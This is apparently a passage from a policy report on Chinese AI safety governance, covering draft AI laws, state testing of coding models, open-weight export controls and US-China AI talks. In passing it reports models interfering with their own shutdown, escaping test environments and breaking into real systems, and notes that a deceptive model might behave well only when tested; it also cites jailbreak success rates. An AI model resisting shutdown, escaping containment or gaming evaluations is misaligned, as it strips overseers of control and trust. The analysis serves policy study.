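Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences leads the group that published first, in August 2023. Its proposal includes licences for high-risk uses of AI. Version 3.0, from March 2025, would also protect whistleblowers who report major harms or the deliberate distortion of safety assessments, according to Concordia AI. Government departments would have to set up channels for such reports, and employers could not retaliate. For example, if a company's ethics committee hid a finding that a model could help make a pathogen, a scientist there could report it to the government with some legal protection.

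Zhang and Yang put more emphasis on liability and copyright in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. Their group's draft specifies when developers, providers or users are liable for misuse, and would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

A group at Nanjing University published a third draft on 9 April 2026. It is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, because it is meant as a basic law that leaves details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for four parallel statutes: the basic law and one each on risk, innovation and the government's own use of AI. The draft would ban several uses of AI, including those that harm national security, support terrorism or manipulate minors. Its list of high-risk activities includes critical infrastructure and systems capable of "social mobilization" or "cross-border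 diffusion" that could cause systemic risk.

The ban on terrorism would apply to someone who used a model to build a weapon. It would do less about a developer whose model had the necessary knowledge but had not yet been misused. In Concordia AI's summary, neither list includes a model's knowledge of weapons or its ability to evade oversight. Both would fit naturally in Chen's separate statute on risk, but the legislature might not pass that statute until years after the basic law took effect.

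In October 2026 scholars at Zhejiang University proposed another draft AI law. Legal scholars told Caixin (*浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉*, 2026) that it protects users' rights and responds to companies' complaints about repeated compliance checks, too many procedures before launch and heavy burdens on smaller firms. Companies may therefore have their own reasons to want a national law, and their support could bring it forward. But they would be hoping for fewer checks before launch, and a test for dangerous abilities would add another.

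### A power to suspend dangerous AI

Zhou went further in an essay that Concordia AI covered in late 2025. Citing scientists who warn that misaligned superintelligent systems could threaten human survival, he proposed a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. Zhou sees this as a step to take after China has passed a comprehensive law, and he wants strict conditions on the power to prevent abuse.

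A ministry cannot currently order such a halt on its own authority, and his proposal addresses that weakness. A suspension could apply to a model still in development, when nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights.

Deciding when to use the power would be harder. If the State Council needed proof that a model was about to escape control, it would almost always act too late. If a vague suspicion were enough, officials could use the power against a company they disliked for other reasons, which is the abuse Zhou worries about. A failed test or a serious incident might be a workable trigger, but the State Council would need to hear of it. Zhou's safety valve would therefore work much better with the whistleblower channels in his model law and a duty on companies to report dangerous results.

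Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later, but he acknowledges that Chinese legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

### Four explanations for the gap

#### The danger seems remote

CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in November 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. Regulators who share this view would naturally address the risks to lonely teenagers first. This explanation fits loss of control fairly well but weapons less well, because TC260 attributes the weapons danger to knowledge models can already learn from ordinary training data.

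It has also become harder to defend since TC260 reported in September 2026 on models that had interfered with their own shutdown. If regulators were waiting mainly because the risk seemed distant, such incidents should soon lead CAICT to raise its ranking and regulators to start drafting rules. If CAICT raises the ranking but regulators still have no draft after a year or so, that would suggest something else is holding them back.

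#### Growth comes first

There is plenty of evidence that officials fear slowing the industry. When Jiang Yi promised in July to speed up work on an AI law, he mentioned it after innovation, applications and support for new companies. The dangers he named were AI's effects on the economy, jobs and income distribution, according to *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily that legislation should give a prominent place to innovation and remove obstacles to AI's development.

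Similar worries came up when the Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes was being drafted. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University said on state television that the most debated concern was that rules might hold back technology and industry. He added that "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全), according to CCTV's *人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "security" and "safety", so Shen was using safety as an argument for development.

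Concern for growth explains why China has no licensing system for powerful models and no power to suspend their development, since both could cost companies a great deal. It explains less well why China also lacks cheap duties, such as having to tell the government that a model can help make a pathogen. If officials introduce reporting duties soon but continue to avoid licences, concern for growth has probably shaped the rules. If they don't introduce even reporting duties, growth cannot be the whole reason.

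#### Narrow rules come before broad ones

Zhi says that China makes rules for particular fields first and will pass a unified law when the conditions are right, by which he means that lawmakers should understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well the existing rules work. Liaowang (*AI立法地方探路*, 2026), a magazine published by Xinhua, describes local AI laws as exploratory steps toward more forward-looking safety regulation. According to Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), scholars broadly agree that China should neither pass one comprehensive law at once nor let the technology develop unchecked.

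This is a persuasive explanation of why China has no AI law, but not of why it has no narrow rule on weapons. A rule for models that can help design pathogens would cover far fewer companies than the rule on AI companions, and regulators could have written it first. The mandatory standard on agents will be a useful test of the explanation. If regulators follow it with a rule on testing the most capable models before release, the step-by-step method will have slowly reached the larger dangers.

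#### Nobody has an agreed test

Regulators find it easier to require something they can check. Experts interviewed by Procuratorate Daily describe the problem as the "Collingridge dilemma", in which a new technology is easiest to regulate early, when its dangers are hard to foresee, and by the time they are clear, regulating it is much harder. The Supreme People's Court was cautious about such uncertainty. When it published its opinion, it explained that it had left out questions on which it could not find consensus until courts have more experience.

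Loss of control is hard to test for, because a deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well in it. Lawmakers could still require companies to keep records, report incidents and maintain a way to shut a system down, none of which depends on a perfect test. Weapons knowledge is easier to measure, because testers can ask a model for help with a dangerous procedure and have specialists judge the answer, although they would have to keep the questions secret. If regulators make a rule on weapons knowledge but leave loss of control in advisory documents, the lack of a test will look like the main difference between the two.

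The remoteness of the danger and the lack of a test explain much of the delay on loss of control, but much less of the delay on weapons, where concern for growth probably matters more. It may also matter that no Chinese body is clearly responsible for judging how dangerous the most advanced models are, whereas the CAC could take charge of AI companions as another online service. Officials may also be dealing with weapons risks in private talks with developers.

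The State Council published its last two legislative plans in May, so the next one should appear around May 2027. If it lists a draft AI Law for submission, that would be encouraging but inconclusive, since the 2023 and 2024 plans did too. A draft published for comment would be much better evidence, especially if it included a duty to test for dangerous abilities or a power like the one Zhou proposes.

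## How the state tests models and treats their release

No binding rule requires Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but state bodies run some tests of their own, and officials have to respond when a company wants to publish a powerful model. What they do can show which warnings they are willing to spend money or lose business over.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

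CAICT, MIIT's think tank, has tested 15 open-source models that write computer code. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four came from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI. CAICT released ratings in July 2025 and the full results that November.

The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty or invented code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They used three types of task, whose main results AI Safety in China reports:

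- **Text to code.** The user describes a program in words and the model writes it. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced tricks to get past the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.
- **Code to code.** The user supplies a program and the model rewrites it. The models resisted malicious requests 53.7 per cent of the time.
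- **Code to text.** The model explains a program. It made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse.

Overall, CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, its mildest grade. It rated three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 32.7 per cent chance of success, three attempts would produce working attack code about 70 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once may refuse again, but the single-attempt figure probably understates a patient amateur's chance of success.

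A model that can write working code may still fail to carry out an attack. In *PACEbench*, a 2025 study by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and others, seven leading models managed some simple break-ins, did much worse on networks with several machines, and never got past real defences such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That conclusion is now out of date, because by September 2026 TC260 was writing about models that had escaped test environments and broken into real systems.

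CAICT kept most of its results anonymous, as ChinAI points out. A bank choosing a coding model can learn that two of the 15 models tested were high-risk, but may not learn which two. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it also makes it harder for everyone who uses their models to judge the risks.

In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found that 6 per cent of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk". A safety researcher might check the same reasoning for signs that the model was planning to deceive someone.

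### Why CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks

CAICT published the coding results alongside a 58-page report on AI safety. The report has a method for deciding which dangers governments and companies should deal with first, based on how severe and how likely the harm is, and how mature the technology is.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technical maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
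| Serious harms from current systems | High | High | Already present | High |
| Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium-low |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Risks such as those from proof-of-concept applications get the lowest priority.

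The ranking is hard to defend as a measure of expected harm, which is severity multiplied by likelihood. Suppose an accident would kill ten million people and has a one in a thousand chance of happening this decade. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, far worse than most data leaks. CAICT must either think loss of control is extremely unlikely in the near term or give severity less weight than this calculation does. Counting maturity separately from likelihood also lowers the rank of loss of control twice, because the technology's immaturity is one reason the accident seems unlikely.

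The ranking makes more sense as a list of what regulators can usefully do now. They can order a hospital to secure its chatbot, but nobody knows how to make a deceptive model reliably honest. CAICT also asks for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, and discusses "alignment resistance" as a frontier risk. But the ranking gives officials little reason to address loss of control quickly.

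The report doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those risks.

CAICT acknowledges one limit of Chinese testing. It says Chinese and foreign tests use similar methods, but foreign tests tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

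CAICT's first safety benchmark, from April 2024, covered traits including models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding wrote that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucinations, or made-up answers, and he thought the benchmark was shrinking. He later corrected himself because he had missed the coding tests. CAICT had expanded its work on cyberattacks, but that does not show that it still tests for power-seeking.

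### The tests of 2026

For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register their products, planned the tests for June and July, and promised to issue certificates and publish results. It offered tests of coding models, platforms for developing large models, AI smartphones, and agents that automate security work. Another test is titled "AI coding autonomy rate", which is ambiguous because "autonomy" in Chinese technology policy often means independence from foreign suppliers.

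A certificate gives a careful company something to show its customers, but a company that expects to fail can choose not to register. Voluntary tests may therefore miss the models that most need testing. The coding study had less of this problem because anyone can download an open-source model and test it without the developer's help.

MIIT is also supporting a new benchmark, which its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre asked companies and experts to help build on 13 July 2026 (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). The centre said existing frameworks could not meet complex safety needs. The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and to combine automated stress tests with human checks.

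The benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories, as does the national standard behind the CAC's content test, so the centre very probably reused the standard's list. If so, "value alignment" here mainly means acceptable output. Tests against "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, would still be useful for other dangers, because people use the same tricks to get help with a weapon as to get forbidden political content. But a test without questions about weapons cannot show how well the safeguards block such requests.

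### A safety association without powers

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) emerged at the Paris AI summit in early 2025 as China's counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described it as pivotal for China's governance of frontier AI but facing "substantial domestic challenges".

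CnAISDA is a network of organisations, unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, which is a single government body with its own testers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical of how China governs strategic technologies. Paul Triolo, one of the contributors, thinks Chinese safety organisations divide the work, with those in Shanghai building the technical systems for testing and those in Beijing, including Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi's safety institute, working out which risks to test for.

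Triolo thinks the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory may be China's most capable tester. It trains large models and runs OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of tests. But he finds little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings automatically influence regulators. The laboratory also develops models that compete with those it might judge, which could give a company a reasonable excuse for refusing to hand over a model.

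Britain's institute, not a Chinese one, found that Kimi K3 could get out of a test environment. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments and envisage independent researchers auditing open models, but that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

The Asia Society report contains differing views on how much has changed. Triolo writes that China has largely settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found that companies treat safety as compliance and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Both can be right, because Triolo is mostly describing researchers, while Graylin is describing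 the regulators and companies that decide what gets released.

Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions make Chinese models less safe by leaving companies with less computing power for tests. The argument is convenient for those making it, and companies could still spend more of their existing computing power on safety.

### Promises by companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. These give CAICT a reason to ask a company what it has done, but no power to inspect a company that declines to answer. Breaking the commitments carries no penalty.

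In an interview that ChinAI summarises, Zhang Linghan, the law professor behind one of the scholars' draft AI laws, says that Chinese regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. She says it does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

### Concordia AI's risk monitoring

Concordia AI runs a platform that tests leading models for dangers that CAICT gives less attention. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

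Concordia AI had launched a second version of the platform in July, so changes in its tests may explain part of the rise. The first-quarter finding is easier to interpret and fits what the state rewards. Training a model for the CAC's content test can also help it refuse requests for malware, but making the model easier to shut down does not improve its score.

The organisation has no official power over companies. State media, including People's Daily, covered the first version of its platform in 2025, so officials evidently do not object to a private group publishing worrying results. However, officials have not made companies act on those results.

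### The case for publishing weights

Tests matter most before a developer releases a model's weights, because released weights cannot be recalled. China nonetheless encourages companies to release them. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), Moonshot launched the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi Jinping praised open source in Shanghai, and within a day the model had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a well-known coding leaderboard. Moonshot published the full weights on 27 July, a day early.

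*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) attributes the policy partly to a shortage of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models with their own hardware, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to those models. It also makes Chinese technology a standard abroad. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built a model on it.

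There is also a security argument for openness. A government or army that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off the service. In this argument *anquan* plainly means security, and openness increases it. Openness also helps people defending against cyberattacks. The Straits Times reports that the American company Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

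Companies also have commercial reasons to release their models' weights. A product director at Zhipu said that doing so made the company famous and won the trust of American customers who would not use a Chinese company's online service. But ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has kept some of its best models closed, so Chinese companies are not required to release weights.

### The risks that officials and scholars concede

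Like TC260's Framework, an official CAICT report from 2025 warns about open models. Its authors include people from MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security. The report gives the example of KawaiiGPT, a tool for hackers that criminals had spread on a code-sharing site and that users could install in under five minutes. ChinAI adds that outside analysts found such tools technically underwhelming, so the example is evidence of how easily they spread more than of how much damage they do.

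Foreign evaluators have found stronger reasons for concern. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading American models in capability but far behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Lawfare reports that a joint American and British evaluation put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier.

A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little for China's security. He argued that few people have the computers to run such large models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has the computers, already has stronger models. His argument is reasonable for large cyberattacks, which may need many agents working at once, but weak for weapons, because a terrorist may need only a few good answers and could get them by running the model on a rented server.

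Chinese legal scholars have proposed sorting models into tiers. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models should only have to file them. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would in principle not publish technology central to national security. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban the release of weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons.

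A tiered system needs a way to tell which tier a model belongs in. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that without reliable tests some models will be put in the wrong tier, and that an open model wrongly released because of a badly set threshold spreads worldwide. China's tests are particularly weak for sorting models into tiers. CAICT has figures on malware, which could help to place a coding model, but its November report has nothing comparable on pathogens.

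### GLM-5.3 and the July talks

In September 2026 Concordia AI reported on a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In a staged release, a developer first limits who can use a model or how, and opens it up later. This gives the developer time to find and fix weaknesses while it can still withdraw the model. By 22 October the weights were public, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Publishing the weights largely ends the benefit of a staged release, because any weakness found later will be in every copy.

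No binding rule required Zhipu to do this. The company may have been cautious for its own reasons, but it may also have been listening to officials. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS, the options went as far as barring the models' public release.

Yet the heads of Chinese AI companies told Graylin the same month that nobody in government was pressing them to close their models. He offers three possible explanations: the companies did not yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than a general ban. The draft the ministry published in October supports the third explanation.

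### The export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The proposal would ban the export of 14, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and require licences for the other 26, including AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. The controls would also cover top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

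The public could comment on the plan until 15 November, but one requirement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the commerce ministry.

The state's treatment of a model that contains restricted technology depends on how the model leaves China, as the commerce ministry's spokesperson explained in a published interview.

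| How foreigners get the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | Outside the controls |
| As open source | Automatic licence |
| From the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Through other local deployment abroad | Licence required |

Automatic licences would let exports proceed almost as soon as the company declares them. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt. AI Safety in China therefore described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

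### Fear of harm or fear of losing technology

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson repeated Xi's phrases about inherent and secondary risks and about always keeping AI under human control, and warned that non-state groups could use malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure. The proposed ban on that technology supports this explanation, because it would stop even profitable sales. So does the list's biomedical ban on exporting technology for work with pathogens, which the ministry justifies on biosecurity grounds.

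Other parts of the plan are hard to explain this way. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That suits trade secrets better than dangerous tools, since an outdated tool for attacking power stations can still do harm. The controls don't cover online access, through which a foreign criminal could misuse a model without having its weights. Companies must also register when a foreigner gains control of a technology's owner, a rule that concerns takeovers more than accidents.

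Press reports from July also suggest that officials feared losing technology. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that the commerce ministry asked companies how to stop the West from acquiring advanced technology and star start-ups, and that officials discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. In October, analysts quoted in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, said that updating the catalogue was necessary to prevent the "outflow of core technologies".

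Officials could mainly fear losing technology and still let companies give models away, because the weights are only part of a company's technology. A foreign rival that downloads GLM-5.3 doesn't get Zhipu's training data, engineers or methods, and the ministry had also discussed limits on sending training data abroad. China can keep much of its know-how at home and still gain foreign users for the finished model.

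Fear of attacks seems to best explain the list's bans on malicious code and pathogen technology, while fear of losing an advantage seems to best explain most of its controls on large models. Neither set of restrictions does much about a model that its developer cannot control, because keeping a model inside China does not make it controllable. The spokesperson did mention preventing technology from getting out of control (失控), but in the same phrase as preventing its improper spread.

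### Where conduct and documents clash

In September, TC260 published the third edition of the Framework, which warns that developers cannot repair every copy of an open model. A month later, the commerce ministry proposed to license open-source releases almost automatically. The licences would give the state a record of who released what, but the ministry did not mention a safety test as a condition. A company could apparently follow the export rules and still publish a model that CAICT would rate as high-risk.

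Officials could reply that today's models are not yet dangerous enough to hold back, and that they could add a test to the licence later. This would explain why they let Moonshot publish Kimi K3 ten days after Xi asked for quicker measures against loss of control. The argument is harder to make about hacking, because CAICT had already rated 11 of 15 open coding models as medium or high risk in 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

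In July, by contrast, the published texts made officials seem more relaxed about release than they were. Xi was praising open source in public, but the commerce ministry had already been discussing with companies whether to restrict their best models. Outsiders learned of the talks through the press, and some similar talks may never have become public.

The ministry may soon have to decide whether the malicious-code ban covers general coding models, which can also write attack code, as CAICT's own figures show. It will be hard to distinguish a banned generator of malicious code from a coding model that sometimes produces it. Companies can go on publishing models like GLM-5.3 if the ministry applies the ban only to specialised tools. But if it ever refuses a licence for a general model because of what the model can do, the export rule will become China's first real check on release.

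## What China says and signs abroad

China's commerce ministry was talking to American officials about AI a few weeks before it proposed the October export controls. Other Chinese officials had been discussing AI's dangers at foreign summits since 2023. The texts they signed or published often contain stronger language on risk than China's binding rules, but most commit China to little that another government could check.

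| Text | Language on risk | What it commits China to |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (October 2023) | Keep AI always under human control; prevent misuse by terrorists | Nothing specific; a proposal to other countries |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Further meetings and shared research |
| Understanding with the United States (November 2024) | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | A political promise, without inspections |
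| Global AI Governance Action Plan (July 2025) | Shared tests, emergency response, exchange of threat information | Nothing by itself; it appeared in a conference's name |
| Arms control white paper (November 2025) | Growing risks from AI combined with dual-use chemicals | Nothing new; a statement of policy |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Coordinated governance, the last of three aims | A member state's duties |
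| Agreement with the United States (September 2026) | AI-related risks and incidents | Holding a dialogue and setting up an alert channel |

### Declarations and promises, 2023 to 2025

In the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Chinese government called for risk-graded tests and human control of AI. It also opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries, a complaint about American policy. Chinese diplomats still make that complaint. On 16 November 2026, after the United States had signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed "small circles", according to China News Service's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026).

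Two weeks after announcing the initiative, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm, whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and linked the problem of control to whether AI follows human intent. That link is closer to what safety researchers mean by "alignment" than anything in Xi Jinping's 2026 speech in Shanghai. However, China's diplomats accepted the wording but might not have chosen it themselves, since Britain led the drafting.

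The understanding of November 2024 is much narrower. Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. This rules out an AI system that could order a launch, but not one that sorts radar signals or advises a commander, even though a false alarm from such a system might persuade a person to launch. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but a leader's promise to a rival about nuclear weapons carries more weight than a sentence that 28 countries negotiated.

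The Action Plan of July 2025 contains the most practical safety proposals. According to Concordia AI, these include risk assessments, emergency response, research on making models easier to interpret, systems for tracing misuse and a global framework for sharing information on threats. The plan also proposes platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. A regulator in Brazil could then accept a test done in Shanghai, which would help Chinese companies sell abroad and help Brazil judge their models.

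The Action Plan also proposed an "open source compliance system" and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. China's own plan for automatic export licences does not go that far. But the Action Plan came out under the World AI Conference's name, not directly from the government, and Concordia AI found no public sign of which agencies would carry it out.

The State Council's information office issued the November 2025 arms control white paper, which gives its warning about AI and dual-use chemicals more authority, but the paper creates no new obligation. China's firmer duties on weapons come from two older treaties that do not mention AI. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to outlaw chemical weapons work by their own people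 and companies. A Chinese official who wanted a domestic rule on models with weapons knowledge could cite these treaties without waiting for a new declaration.

Experts can say more about AI risk than diplomats because they do not sign for a government. An expert report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing with close ties to the CAC, discusses threats to human survival. In July 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying signed the "Shanghai Consensus" with Geoffrey Hinton and other foreign scientists. The signatories warned that future systems might deceive people and escape human control, and called for limits on AI behaviour that all countries could verify. Hinton also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, so at least one of China's top officials has had the chance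 to hear these worries directly, though the official accounts do not show which risks they discussed.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same conference in July 2025. The government tentatively chose Shanghai for its headquarters and gave it three aims. The first two, cooperating on innovation and narrowing the gap between countries with and without AI, are about spreading the technology. The third is to coordinate governance so that AI is beneficial.

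Ministers and officials from more than 30 countries and international bodies met at the conference, and Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited other countries to help design the organisation. Yin Hejun, the science minister, told the meeting that technological monopolies and unequal access were major problems. Concordia AI thought the meeting was mainly about cooperation among developing countries, and noted that the official summary did not emphasise safety.

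By July 2026 the proposal had become the World AI Cooperation Organization, and in November China's legislature ratified its founding agreement. Ratification makes the agreement China's firmest international commitment on AI. But a state can be a full member of an international organisation without testing any AI models. The organisation would matter more for safety if members used it to run the shared tests proposed in the Action Plan.

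The CAC also issued an international initiative on agents in July 2026. Foreign governments and companies can support such an initiative, but it does not oblige them to do anything.

### The talks with Washington

Chinese and American officials met once in Geneva, in May 2024, to discuss AI risks. Two years later, at their summit in Beijing, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to launch new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument for an American audience, but it would make a Chinese security official more cautious about what to disclose.

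On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out US controls on chip exports and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Beijing accepted within the week, and on 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two countries would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents.

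The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and that the next exchange would take place "by" November. The Chinese statement says they agreed "on the establishment" of an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in" November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept "AI".

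Neither quoted statement defines "incident", which might mean an agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network, a stolen model or a failed safety test in a laboratory. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. During one, officials would have little time to work out whom to call and whether to believe the answer.

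The need is clearest when an accident looks like an attack. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and started probing American power stations, American defenders would see an intrusion from China and might suspect the Chinese military. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation if the Americans trusted it. At the September summit the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An incident like this might require both channels at once.

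It is unclear who in Beijing would send the warning. The foreign ministry usually conducts AI diplomacy, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held September's AI talks within the trade negotiations, and the commerce ministry announced them. On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the reporter to the Chinese department in charge, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). If the dialogue stays within the trade talks, a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

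### What followed in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides in the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even an exchange limited to methods could help China's testers, particularly on pathogens. But each country would have to be careful, because a rival could also use a good test for dangerous hacking ability to measure its own progress towards it.

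Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination to guard against AI's "security risks" and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". "Security" probably translates *anquan*, which can also mean "safety", a better fit with the words on human control. Trump mentioned "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. While in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

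A day later, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear understanding of 2024, but "major" could still allow autonomous drones in a small clash, and "involved" could mean only that a person presses a button.

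Xinhua's account of the meeting contains no military agreement. The Chinese government may have agreed to one and preferred not to publicise it, perhaps to avoid restricting its armed forces. Or Bessent may have read a military meaning into Xi's general sentence about human control. Both governments published the nuclear promise in 2024, so until Beijing confirms the reported military agreement, it is weaker evidence of what China has accepted.

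Xinhua also does not mention a round of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen, or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had expected. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes AI chips as one of the main unresolved disputes between the countries. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

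### The reply to calls for a slowdown

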